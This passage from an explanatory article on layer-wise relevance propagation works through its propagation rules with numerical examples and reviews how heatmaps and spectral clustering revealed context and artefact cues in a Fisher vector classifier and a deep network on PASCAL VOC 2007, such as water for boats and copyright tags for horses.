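Many different heatmaps satisfy this equation, as Bach and colleagues point out. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 4 and receives 3 from the boat, 2 from the water and −1 from the sky, giving a weighted sum that is also 4. We could divide the relevance in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring signs, which gives 2 to the boat, 1.33 to the water and 0.67 to the sky. These shares add up to 4, but the sky counts as evidence for the boat even though it lowered the score. So LRP also needs a rule for dividing each unit's relevance, and different rules give different heatmaps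 for the same classifier and photograph.

### The epsilon rule and the alpha-beta rule

Let $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ be the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$, and let $z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}$ be their sum. The *epsilon rule* divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

With $\epsilon$ close to zero, the boat gets $\frac{3}{4}\times 4=3$, the water 2 and the sky −1, just as in a linear model. The scores can become extreme when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the sky had contributed −4.99, the sum would be 0.01, and a relevance of 1 would give the boat 300, the water 200 and the sky −499.

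A larger $\epsilon$ keeps the divisor away from zero but loses some relevance. With $\epsilon=1$, the divisor in the original example is 5, and the three inputs get 2.4, 1.6 and −0.8. These add up to 3.2, so 0.8 is lost. The water still gets two-thirds as much as the boat because $\epsilon$ shrinks everything within one unit by the same factor, but that factor differs between units. A unit whose sum is 4 passes on 80% of its relevance, while one whose sum is 0.1 passes on only 9%. The rule changes the heatmap's pattern as well as its total, because units whose inputs nearly cancel pass on a smaller share of their relevance. A unit's constant term, or bias, can also absorb relevance under either rule.

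The *alpha-beta rule* avoids the small divisor by handling positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i=\sum_j\big(\alpha\,s_{ij}^{+}-\beta\,s_{ij}^{-}\big)\,R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

Here $s_{ij}^{+}$ is input $i$'s share of all the positive contributions to unit $j$, and $s_{ij}^{-}$ is its share of all the negative ones. Some papers write the same rule with a negative $\beta$ and the condition $\alpha+\beta=1$. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the boat gets $2\times\frac{3}{5}\times4=4.8$ and the water gets $2\times\frac{2}{5}\times4=3.2$. The sky is the only negative input, so it gets $-1\times4=-4$, and the total is again 4.

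| Rule | Boat | Water | Sky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes only, signs ignored | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon$ near 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon=1$ | 2.4 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 4.8 | 3.2 | −4.0 | 4.0 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The sky receives −4 although it contributed only −1, and this score does not depend on the size of the contribution. Whenever a unit has any negative inputs, they share $-\beta R_j$ between them, whether they barely lowered the sum or almost cancelled it. Negative relevance under this rule therefore shows where the evidence against the class lies, but it is a poor measure of how much that evidence mattered.

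Researchers chose between the rules mostly from experience. According to the 2017 tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ worked well on the Caffe reference network used in the 2016 comparison, while $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ was more stable on a deeper network. Lapuschkin and colleagues list three settings for their network: the epsilon rule with $\epsilon=1$, the epsilon rule with $\epsilon=100$, and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$.

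Later work combined the rules. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, explain that the epsilon rule, applied throughout a network like this, gives nearly the same map as multiplying each pixel by the slope of the score at that pixel. In deep networks these slopes vary erratically from one pixel to the next, so the map looks like noise. The alpha-beta rule gives smoother maps but tends to highlight the same regions whichever class is being explained. A composite scheme uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. Some versions also spread relevance evenly over each unit's inputs in the lowest layer.

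### Conservation in newer networks

Vision transformers need further rules. They cut a picture into tiles and combine information between them using learned weights that depend on the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a common solution, which is to treat those weights and the network's normalisation statistics as constants while passing relevance backwards.

Normalisation causes trouble because its output stays the same when its whole input doubles. If one multiplies each input by its slope, the products add up to zero and the relevance vanishes. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extended an earlier transformer version of LRP to five newer designs in the obvious way, and found that relevance either dropped to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over. The heatmaps still peaked on the object, so one can detect the failure only by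 adding up the relevance and comparing it with the score. Their new rules, one for each of four basic kinds of operation, restored conservation on the transformer families they covered.

Nobody has settled on a single rule for ordinary convolutional networks either. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) compares several on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. One test keeps the 10% of pixels with the highest relevance and blurs the rest. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, 41% of the photographs kept their class. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each unit according to its activity raised this to 47%, and measuring activity differently raised it to 53%.

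### From the Fisher vector back to the photograph

For the Fisher vector classifier, relevance passes from the score to the entries of the vector, then to the descriptors, and then to the pixels. The top of the classifier is linear, so Lapuschkin and colleagues can calculate the relevance of entry $d$ directly:

$$R_d^{(3)}=w_d\,\phi(x)_d+\frac{b}{V}$$

where $V$ is the number of entries, each of which takes an equal part of the offset $b$. They treat power and L2 normalisation as part of this linear stage, so an entry's relevance passes through both unchanged. L2 normalisation has the same property that causes trouble in transformers, and this avoids it.

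An entry of the vector is a sum over descriptors, so the epsilon rule applies again, with descriptors as the inputs. If $m_d(l)$ is what descriptor $l$ contributes to entry $d$, then

$$R_l^{(2)}=\sum_d\frac{m_d(l)}{\sum_{l'}m_d(l')+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\sum_{l'}m_d(l')\big)}\,R_d^{(3)}$$

If no descriptor contributes to an entry at all, its relevance goes to all descriptors equally.

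The original method for bag-of-words models mostly assumed that contributions were positive, as they are when a model counts visual words. Fisher vector statistics include positive and negative contributions, which cancel almost exactly for a typical mix of patches. In a photograph with 1,000 descriptors, each belonging wholly to one cluster, every descriptor in a cluster with a weight of 0.02 adds $(1-0.02)/\sqrt{0.02}\approx6.93$ to that cluster's count, and every other descriptor adds $-0.02/\sqrt{0.02}\approx-0.14$. If the cluster has 21 descriptors, one more than usual, they contribute 145.52 in total and the other 979 contribute −138.45, which leaves 7.07.

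Suppose this entry has a relevance of 0.05. Without a stabiliser, the 21 descriptors get 1.03 between them and the other 979 get −0.98. The entry hardly affects the score, yet it adds about twenty times its own relevance to the heatmap as positive values and about as much again as negative values. With $\epsilon=100$, the two groups get 0.068 and −0.065. A cluster that holds 600 of the 1,000 descriptors has a sum of about 4,100, so the same $\epsilon$ removes only 2% of its relevance. A large $\epsilon$ therefore removes most of the relevance of visual words that are about as common in this photograph as in any other.

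Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried distributing relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions. This loses no relevance and never divides by a number close to zero, but it treats descriptors that lowered an entry the same as those that raised it. They chose $\epsilon=100$ because it did best in a test that replaces the most relevant descriptors, even though it does not conserve relevance.

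In the last step, each descriptor spreads its relevance evenly over the pixels of its patch, and each pixel adds up what it receives:

$$R_p^{(1)}=\sum_{l\,\text{covering}\,p}\frac{R_l^{(2)}}{|\text{area}(l)|}$$

Spreading a descriptor's relevance evenly over its patch is a stopgap, because the descriptor does not record which pixel produced which number. This makes Fisher vector heatmaps coarser than the network's. A patch that lies half on the hull and half on the water gives half its relevance to each, even if only the edge of the hull mattered.

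Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) made these maps sixteen times finer in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*. A SIFT descriptor divides its patch into a four-by-four grid of cells, and they traced relevance back to each cell. In one photograph of a chair, the finer map showed that the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the chair's structure, which had been hard to see in the coarse map. They chose the stabiliser for this version, again 100, by looking at the results.

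### Replacing the most relevant descriptors

If a heatmap correctly identifies the regions that matter, altering those with the highest relevance should lower the classifier's score quickly. The usual test for neural networks alters pixels. For the Fisher vector classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced the descriptors instead, because altered pixels can themselves look like evidence for a class. A blurred patch may resemble sky, water or cloth, which would favour "aeroplane", "boat" or "person", and random colours create sharp edges that SIFT descriptors pick up.

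The procedure ranks a photograph's descriptors by relevance and replaces the first 10,000 in batches of 100. The replacements are random draws from the Gaussian mixture model, so they resemble patches from photographs in general. On average such patches contribute about zero to the Fisher vector, which makes replacing a descriptor close to deleting it. After each batch, the program computes the score again. The measure of quality is the average drop over the $I=100$ batches,

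$$A=\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\big(f(x)-f(x^{(i)})\big)$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the photograph after $i$ batches. The researchers also recorded how often the classifier changed its answer from yes to no. They ran the test five times on each of 5,774 correct detections in the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, or 28,870 runs in all.

Scores fell faster when the program replaced descriptors in order of relevance than when it replaced them at random. So the ranking picks out patches that the classifier depends on, and a high rank for water is some evidence that the classifier is using the water.

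But the test depends only on the order of the descriptors, not on how much relevance each one has. Squaring every relevance while keeping its sign would leave the result unchanged, yet it would shift much of the relevance from weakly relevant patches to strongly relevant ones. Any measure that adds up relevance over a region also needs the amounts to be right. The test also stops at the descriptors, so it doesn't check the even spread of relevance over pixels. And because the researchers used it to choose $\epsilon$, it is a less independent check on the final setting. Beating random replacement is still useful evidence, because a meaningless heatmap would only match it.

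### The outside-inside ratio

To measure context, Lapuschkin and colleagues compare the average relevance of a pixel outside the object's bounding box with the average relevance of a pixel inside it:

$$\mu=\frac{m(P_{\text{out}})}{m(P_{\text{in}})},\qquad m(P)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}R_p^{(1)}$$

$P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ are the sets of pixels outside and inside the box, and $m(P)$ is the average relevance over the $|P|$ pixels of a set $P$. A heatmap with the same relevance everywhere has a ratio of 1. A low ratio means relevance is denser on the object.

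Density is easy to confuse with share. Suppose all relevance is positive and the box covers a fraction $a$ of the photograph. The share of relevance outside the box is then

$$s=\frac{\mu(1-a)}{\mu(1-a)+a}$$

In the 2016 study, the ratio for boats was 0.28 for the network and 1.08 for the Fisher vector classifier. If the box covers 20% of the photograph, a ratio of 0.28 puts $0.224/0.424$, or about 53%, of the relevance outside it, and a ratio of 1.08 puts about 81% there. If the box covers 60%, the same ratios put 16% and 42% outside. So even with a ratio of 0.28, most of the relevance can fall on the surroundings if the object is small.

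There is also a discrepancy in how the paper defines the ratio. The text speaks of the distribution of positive relevance, but the printed formula adds up all relevance, positive and negative. Take the unit from before as the whole classifier, with the boat exactly filling a box that covers 20% of the photograph and the water and sky outside it. Counting only positive relevance, the epsilon rule with $\epsilon$ near zero gives

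$$\mu=\frac{2/80}{3/20}\approx0.17$$

If we count both positive and negative relevance, the sky's −1 cancels half of the water's 2, and the ratio drops to 0.08. Under the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the ratio is again 0.17 when we count only positive relevance. Although the water contributed the same amount each time, the printed formula gives −0.04 because the sky's −4 outweighs the water's 3.2.

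This could affect the comparison between the two models. The study used the epsilon rule for the Fisher vector classifier and, among other settings, the alpha-beta rule for the network. If the ratios follow the printed formula, negative relevance in the background could make the network appear to use less context than it does. Negative relevance inside the box would have the opposite effect, and if it nearly cancelled the positive relevance there, the ratio could become very large.

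Boxes also contain some background, so the ratio is inexact, as Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge. The amount of background varies by class, and *Box-driven Class-wise Region Masking and Filling Rate Guided Loss* (2019) uses the average fraction of the box that objects of each class fill to help train a model that outlines them. Suppose an aeroplane fills 40% of its box, and a classifier responds evenly to sky and to nothing else. The other 60% of the box is sky, so the ratio is $1/0.6$, or about 1.7, although none of the relevance is on the aeroplane. If the classifier responded only to the sky right around the wings, the ratio could be close to zero. For the Fisher vector classifier, spreading relevance evenly over patches also carries it across the edge of the box in both directions, which blurs the boundary further.

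Kohlbrenner and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2016 study, later replaced the ratio with the share of positive relevance that falls inside the box. This measure ignores negative relevance and avoids numerical problems with very small or very large boxes. A second version divides that share by the fraction of the photograph the box covers, so an even heatmap scores 1 whatever the size of the object.

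They applied both to the same fine-tuned Caffe network, on about 15,000 pairs of a PASCAL VOC 2007 photograph and a class it contains. An even heatmap would put 32% of its relevance inside the objects' boxes. The alpha-beta rule put 40% of the positive relevance there with $\alpha=1$ and 45% with $\alpha=2$, the epsilon rule 48%, and the composite schemes between 50% and 54%. The choice of rule can therefore change whether most of the same network's relevance appears to fall on the object or on its surroundings. For objects whose boxes cover no more than a quarter of the photograph, the rules put between 16% and 31% inside the box, compared with 10% for an even heatmap.

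Kohlbrenner and colleagues preferred the composite schemes because these schemes put more relevance on the object. That makes sense if the network relies mainly on the object, and they supported this separately by showing that the network's score fell more when they covered the object than when they covered everything else. But heatmaps from a rule chosen for putting relevance on objects cannot be independent evidence that the network uses the objects.

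## The 2016 comparison of Fisher vectors and a deep network on PASCAL VOC

Lapuschkin and colleagues presented their comparison at a computer vision conference in June 2016. Until then, researchers in the PASCAL VOC challenge had mostly speculated about how much classifiers used context. They could expect a Fisher vector classifier to use it, because the method averages over the whole photograph. It was less clear whether deep networks did. Some of the most accurate systems applied a network to many crops of each photograph (one recent ImageNet winner used 144), and a tight crop around an object contains little background. The study used a few large crops instead, so the network could use the surroundings.

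### Accuracy of the two models

The researchers tested both models on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. The Fisher vector classifier reached a mean average precision of 59.99% and the network 72.12%. The conference paper prints 55.99% for the Fisher vector classifier, but the 20 values in its own table average 59.99%, and Lapuschkin and colleagues gave the corrected figure in 2019. (The network's 20 values average 71.76%, slightly less than its printed mean.)

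Both models could have scored slightly higher. Chatfield and colleagues had reported 61.69% with the same Fisher vector software, and the network reached 75.9% when the researchers averaged its scores over 12 to 35 overlapping crops per photograph. They used a single centre crop for the comparison because the heatmaps cover the same area.

The network leads the Fisher vector classifier by 35 percentage points for birds, 34 for dogs and 24 for sheep, but by only 6 for boats and 1 for horses, and it trails by about 1 point for chairs. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked closely at sheep, where the gap is large, and at boats and horses, where it is small. If average precision measured how well a model had learned to recognise the object, the similar scores for boats and horses would mean that the two models had learned each of them about equally well.

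### Boats and aeroplanes

In the heatmaps for two typical boat photographs, the Fisher vector classifier places most of the relevance on the water below the boat, while the network places most of it on the boat itself.

Because two photographs are limited evidence, Lapuschkin and colleagues also averaged the heatmaps over many boat photographs in landscape format. The Fisher vector classifier's average is highest along the bottom, where the water usually is, and the network's is highest in the middle, where the boat usually is. This is better evidence about the Fisher vector classifier than about the network. An average can only be concentrated at the bottom if relevance falls there in many of the photographs, and the classifier has separate entries for the bottom stripe, which allow it to rely on that region. A peak in the middle is harder to interpret, because it could come from the network's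 use of the boat, which photographers tend to put there, or from a heatmap method that favours the centre of the picture for some other reason.

Lapuschkin and colleagues published further examples in 2019 that are more revealing because they include negative relevance. For the Fisher vector classifier, water and unbroken stretches of horizon count towards "boat". Parts of sailing boats in front of the horizon often lower the score for "boat", apparently because they hide the water. In one picture, a person who blocks the view of the water gets strongly negative relevance, even though almost a third of the boat photographs in PASCAL VOC also show a person. The pattern has exceptions, such as a picture in which the masts that cross the horizon count in favour of "boat".

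The network's relevance follows the boats closely, including those below the horizon. It also often falls on people sitting in a boat or working its sails. These people are a context cue, since they often appear with boats but are not part of them. But they are usually inside the boat's bounding box, so the outside-inside ratio counts them as part of the object.

Lapuschkin and colleagues predicted from the heatmaps that the Fisher vector classifier would do drastically worse on boats out of the water, and that the network would be less affected. They did not test this in the 2016 paper. In 2019 they described one relevant case, a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap showed strong evidence against "boat", and the classifier labelled the image "aeroplane". The network's heatmap showed positive relevance along the outline of the wreck. This fits the prediction,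 but one photograph isn't enough to estimate how far average precision would fall on a set of stranded boats, and positive relevance along the outline doesn't mean that the network's total score was high enough to count as a detection.

Aeroplanes are a milder case. The Fisher vector classifier responds to the aeroplane, probably because of its sharp, high-contrast edges, but it also uses clear sky in the top left and top right quadrants. Anything that interrupts the sky there, even part of the aeroplane, gets negative relevance, as a tree would. The network's relevance is mostly on the body of the aeroplane, although a later analysis found that it also used the padding at the edges of some pictures.

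### Sheep

The network's average precision for sheep is 74.04%, compared with 49.58% for the Fisher vector classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps of two photographs to explain the difference.

The Fisher vector classifier relies on the texture of the wool and makes little use of the animal's outline. It also uses the surroundings, with positive relevance on the grass and negative relevance on a human face. The network's relevance lies largely along the border of the sheep, with none on the grass, the face or the wool. The researchers thought the network might miss the wool because it receives smaller pictures; the Fisher vector classifier receives up to three and a half times as many pixels. They concluded that the network is more accurate mainly because it can model the exact shape of a sheep.

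In the heatmaps, relevance along the sheep's border shows that the network responds to edges between the animal and its surroundings, but not that it combines those edges into a whole animal. A short stretch of woolly back against grass could have the same effect. In a companion paper on the same two models, Bach and colleagues observed that both seem to prefer hard edges to texture, which is hard to reconcile with the Fisher vector classifier's apparent response to the texture of wool.

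Later experiments make the "exact shape" explanation less likely. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) gave the widely used convolutional network ResNet-50 a picture that combined a cat's shape with an elephant's skin texture. The network's top answer was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%. They concluded that, unlike people, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape.

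Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that such pictures show which cue wins a conflict, not how much a network needs each cue in ordinary photographs. They removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a ResNet-50 kept:

- 80% after a filter smoothed away the texture
- 83% after they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline but leaves many parts intact
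- 28% after they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, which breaks up the parts as well

They concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape, though modern training reduces this reliance a good deal.

But shuffling a picture may do more damage than smoothing it. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, estimated the damage by measuring how well a fixed set of simple image features could still separate the classes after each alteration. They compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blurring than under warping, which suggests that they depend more on texture than on shape.

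Researchers still disagree about texture and local shape, but neither side claims that the networks rely on the exact outline of a whole sheep. These networks were trained on ImageNet and not fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC, so the results apply to the 2016 network only by analogy. The disagreement also has limited bearing on context, because the wool and the outline are both part of the sheep. The grass and the face matter more for context, and the evidence on those is two photographs and the sheep class's outside-inside ratios, which are low for both models.

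### The copyright tag on horse photographs

The two models have almost the same average precision for horses, 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. In the published example, the network's relevance lies on the horse. Almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lies in the bottom left corner, where there is a small copyright tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the tag out of the picture. The network's heatmap hardly changed, but the strong relevance in the corner of the Fisher vector heatmap disappeared. According to their 2019 paper, the Fisher vector classifier also stopped recognising the photograph as one of a horse. Unlike the heatmaps for boats and sheep, this is a direct test of the suspected cue, because the researchers removed it without altering the horse and the classification changed.

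They found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the benchmark's horse photographs. The tagged pictures came from the same online collection of horse photographs. PASCAL VOC 2007 had been in use for years, and apparently nobody had noticed them. The tags are in both the training and the test photographs, so a classifier that relies on them gets a higher average precision.

The tag is an artefact cue, whereas a classifier that relied on meadows would have learned something true about where horses are often found. The Fisher vector classifier also used real context, responding to the hurdles in other horse photographs, many of which come from show-jumping events.

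The average heatmap for horses also shows high relevance in the bottom left corner, so the tag affected more than one photograph. But the outside-inside ratio would not have revealed the tag's effect, because the Fisher vector classifier's ratio for horses is 0.40, slightly below its average over all classes. An average over photographs can hide a cue that appears in a fifth of them. For example, if the tagged photographs had a ratio of 1.2 and the rest had a ratio of 0.2, the average would also be 0.40.

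### Ratios for all 20 classes

The table combines the average precision and the outside-inside ratios that Lapuschkin and colleagues published for each class. It starts with the class in which the ratio of the Fisher vector classifier (FV) exceeds the network's by the most.

| Class | Ratio, FV | Ratio, network | Average precision, FV (%) | Average precision, network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 | 70.88 | 77.20 |
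| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 | 79.08 | 88.08 |
| Bird | 0.61 | 0.17 | 45.90 | 80.77 |
| Potted plant | 0.55 | 0.37 | 28.62 | 49.99 |
| Cow | 0.38 | 0.22 | 47.60 | 61.10 |
| Cat | 0.34 | 0.21 | 59.92 | 81.10 |
| Dog | 0.31 | 0.18 | 42.28 | 76.17 |
| Television or monitor | 0.34 | 0.21 | 54.33 | 67.08 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Bus | 0.28 | 0.26 | 69.67 | 72.71 |
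| Motorbike | 0.25 | 0.24 | 69.34 | 79.33 |
| Dining table | 0.49 | 0.50 | 58.06 | 64.62 |
| Bicycle | 0.20 | 0.23 | 66.44 | 79.69 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 | 49.31 | 49.48 |
| Train | 0.38 | 0.41 | 82.71 | 87.07 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 | 80.96 | 86.30 |
| Bottle | 0.36 | 0.41 | 27.64 | 35.48 |
| Person | 0.30 | 0.39 | 85.10 | 92.43 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 | 51.92 | 51.04 |

The paper gives no averages over classes, but we can compute them from its figure. The mean ratio is about 0.43 for the Fisher vector classifier and 0.30 for the network, consistent with the researchers' statement that the Fisher vector classifier generally uses more context. Boats, aeroplanes and birds account for about three-quarters of the difference. Without these three classes, the means are about 0.36 and 0.33.

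In each of the table's first ten classes, the Fisher vector classifier's ratio is at least 0.12 higher than the network's. These classes are boats, aeroplanes, all six animals, potted plants and televisions. The other ten include people, all the road and rail vehicles, and most of the household objects. In these, the Fisher vector classifier's ratio is at most 0.02 higher, and in eight of them the network's ratio is higher.

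Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the low ratios for bicycles, cars and motorbikes to the street setting that all three share. For sheep, they point out that the wool lies inside the bounding box. The Fisher vector classifier can therefore have a low ratio without learning what a whole sheep looks like.

The Fisher vector classifier's ratio is below 1 in every class except boats, so even this model usually has denser relevance inside the box than outside it. The ratio for boats, 1.08, is close to what a completely even heatmap would give, so only the heatmaps show that the relevance is on the water and not spread across the picture.

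The 2019 paper defines the ratio using only pixels with positive relevance and averages it over the photographs in each class. If the researchers computed the 2016 values in the same way, negative relevance in the background cannot have made the network appear to use less context. In that case, the human face in the sheep photograph does not count as context, although it lowered the score.

But the ratio depends on which pixels outside the box are averaged. Suppose every pixel inside the box has a relevance of 1, and 400 of the 40,000 pixels outside it have a relevance of 1 while the rest have none. The ratio is 0.01 if the average includes all outside pixels, but 1 if it includes only those with positive relevance. The choice matters most for sparse heatmaps, and the network's are much sparser than the Fisher vector classifier's.

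### Whether the network ignores context

Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. They attributed this partly to the network's higher accuracy, which they believed made context unnecessary even when it would help.

The paper's figure contradicts the claim for several classes. The network's ratio for chairs, 0.68, is higher than the Fisher vector classifier's ratio for any class except boats and aeroplanes. Its ratios for sofas and dining tables, 0.61 and 0.50, are also high. A model that ignored context altogether would have a ratio close to zero, apart from any relevance the heatmap method misplaced. Only the network's ratio for aeroplanes, 0.09, is close to zero.

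In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues offered an explanation for the high ratios of the indoor classes. Chairs, sofas, dining tables, bottles and potted plants often appear together in cluttered living rooms, and each such photograph carries several labels. The features of a sofa therefore often appear in training photographs labelled "chair", and the network learns to use them for both classes. This is a good explanation, but a sofa next to a chair is still a context cue, just as water is for a boat. The researchers had also softened their wording by then, saying that the network predicts *dominantly* from the objects themselves.

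Bach and colleagues, who included most of the same researchers, had already described the network differently in the 2016 companion paper. They found that the two models rely on similar features for most classes, such as the lower half of cars, the wheels of bicycles and the faces of dogs. The network was better at recognising how parts fit together. In one photograph of a dog in the snow, it responded to a nose below eyes, arranged like a dog's face, while the Fisher vector classifier also reacted strongly to black pebbles that looked like eyes.

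They thought that this ability led the network to use more of the things that regularly appear alongside an object, while the Fisher vector classifier used simpler rules. In their example, a chandelier counted as evidence for "chair" in living-room scenes. This observation also comes from only a few pictures, but it is the opposite of what the main paper concluded, and it fits the higher ratio for chairs.

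The table partly supports the explanation based on accuracy. In the ten classes where the network's ratio is clearly lower, its average precision is about 18 points higher on average. In the other ten, the gain is about 6 points. So the network's advantage is generally larger where it relies less on the surroundings. Boats and horses are exceptions. The ratio for boats drops from 1.08 to 0.28, but average precision rises by only 6 points. The ratio for horses drops from 0.40 to 0.28 with almost no gain in average precision.

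Such a pattern also can't show whether the network needs less context because it recognises animals well, or recognises them well because training taught it to rely on the animals themselves. The reason may also be its pre-training on ImageNet, which included many photographs of animals, rather than its design. The same paper found that GoogLeNet, a deeper network, used less context than the Caffe network on ImageNet, so the amount can differ considerably even between two convolutional networks.

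## Grouping heatmaps to find a model's strategies

Finding the copyright tag by looking at individual heatmaps took some luck. About a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, so someone who checks five at random has a one-in-three chance of seeing no tag ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). If a cue appears in only 5% of photographs, someone who checks twenty heatmaps will miss it 36% of the time. Even someone who sees a strange heatmap can easily dismiss it as noise if it is the only one.

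Comparing accuracy doesn't help much either, because the two models score about the same on horses even though only the Fisher vector classifier relies on the tag.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts all the heatmaps for a class into groups, so a person has to look at only a few examples from each group.

### From heatmaps to clusters

For "boat", the program uses LRP to compute a heatmap of the boat score for every test photograph that shows a boat. The Fisher vector classifier accepts photographs of any shape, so its heatmaps differ in size. The program therefore lays a 20 by 20 grid over each heatmap and adds up the relevance in each cell, which turns the heatmap into a list of 400 numbers. Lapuschkin and colleagues got much the same results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

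Next, the program builds a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to the $k$ heatmaps most like it. Here $k$ is the logarithm of the number of photographs, or about 5 for the 172 boat photographs. Let $w_{ij}=1$ if a link joins heatmaps $i$ and $j$ in either direction, and $w_{ij}=0$ otherwise. Heatmaps that resemble each other but not the rest form a group with many links inside it and few to heatmaps outside it.

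To count such groups, the program puts the weights into a matrix $W$ and the number of links of each heatmap on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. The difference $L=D-W$ is the *graph Laplacian*. If we assign a number $v_i$ to every heatmap, then

$$v^{\top}Lv=\frac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

This sum is zero when all linked heatmaps have the same number. If the graph consists of several unconnected groups, each group can have its own number, and $L$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each group. Adding a few links between two groups turns one of these zeros into a small positive value.

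Suppose six heatmaps form two groups of three, with every heatmap linked to the others in its group and to none in the other group. The eigenvalues of the Laplacian $L$ are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the groups changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. There is still a large jump, called an *eigengap*, after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, $D^{-1/2}LD^{-1/2}$, so that they could compare classes with different numbers of photographs.

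The eigengap disappears if the groups overlap too much. In a demonstration with four artificial groups whose centres were 2 units apart, the gap was clear at standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4, but not at 0.8. A class without a clear gap may therefore still contain several overlapping strategies.

The program then groups the heatmaps into clusters with a standard method such as k-means, using each heatmap's entries in the eigenvectors as its coordinates. Another method, t-SNE, can plot the heatmaps as points on a plane, with similar ones close together. Finally, a person looks at the photographs and heatmaps in each cluster and works out what they have in common.

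The eigenvalues also help researchers decide which classes to inspect. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the Fisher vector classifier's classes by second-smallest eigenvalue. Horses and boats had the lowest values, with a noticeable gap before cars in third place.

### Four strategies for horses

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies:

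- a horse, often with its rider
- a copyright tag in a portrait-format photograph
- a copyright tag in a landscape-format photograph
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding events

The two tag clusters probably result from how SpRAy compares heatmaps, not from two different rules in the classifier. SpRAy resizes the heatmaps to a square grid, which distorts portrait and landscape photographs differently. A tag 100 pixels wide covers 4 of the grid's 20 columns in a photograph 500 pixels wide, but 6 in one 333 pixels wide.

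The network's horse heatmaps formed a single cluster. The photographs also formed a single cluster when the researchers clustered them without heatmaps, because the program then grouped them by colour and composition. The tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the heatmap of a classifier that relies on it.

Clustering shows which heatmaps are alike, but not whether the feature they share causes the classification. To test the tag directly, Lapuschkin and colleagues made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in it, but found one after they pasted in a copyright tag. In the earlier test, removing the tag from a horse photograph had made the classifier miss the horse. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that the tag itself matters. But horses are often found in meadows,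 so the tag might not have been enough on a picture of a car in a street.

They also compared the models' recall on horse photographs with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher on tagged photographs, while the network's was about the same on both.

The same comparison was misleading for hurdles, which seemed to help both models. Photographs with hurdles often show the horse from the front in mid-jump, which gives it a tall, narrow bounding box. The network detected every horse in the group with the tallest boxes, and its heatmaps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees, not the hurdles. Without the heatmaps, one might have concluded that the network used the hurdles too.

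However, some neural networks do use the tag. *Bayesian* neural networks have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set, so a single photograph yields a range of heatmaps. Relevance that appears throughout this range is unlikely to be noise. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) applied this idea to the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007 and found, with high certainty, relevance on the copyright tag in one photograph and on the rider in another.

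### The network's aeroplane strategy

SpRAy's most surprising result concerned the deep network, which had looked sound when the researchers inspected its heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes. The analysis of its aeroplane heatmaps gave large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues, which suggested that the network used several distinct strategies. One small cluster contained photographs of aeroplanes against clear blue sky. The relevance lay along the top and bottom borders of these pictures, much of it on *padding*, the strips that the program adds to make a photograph square.

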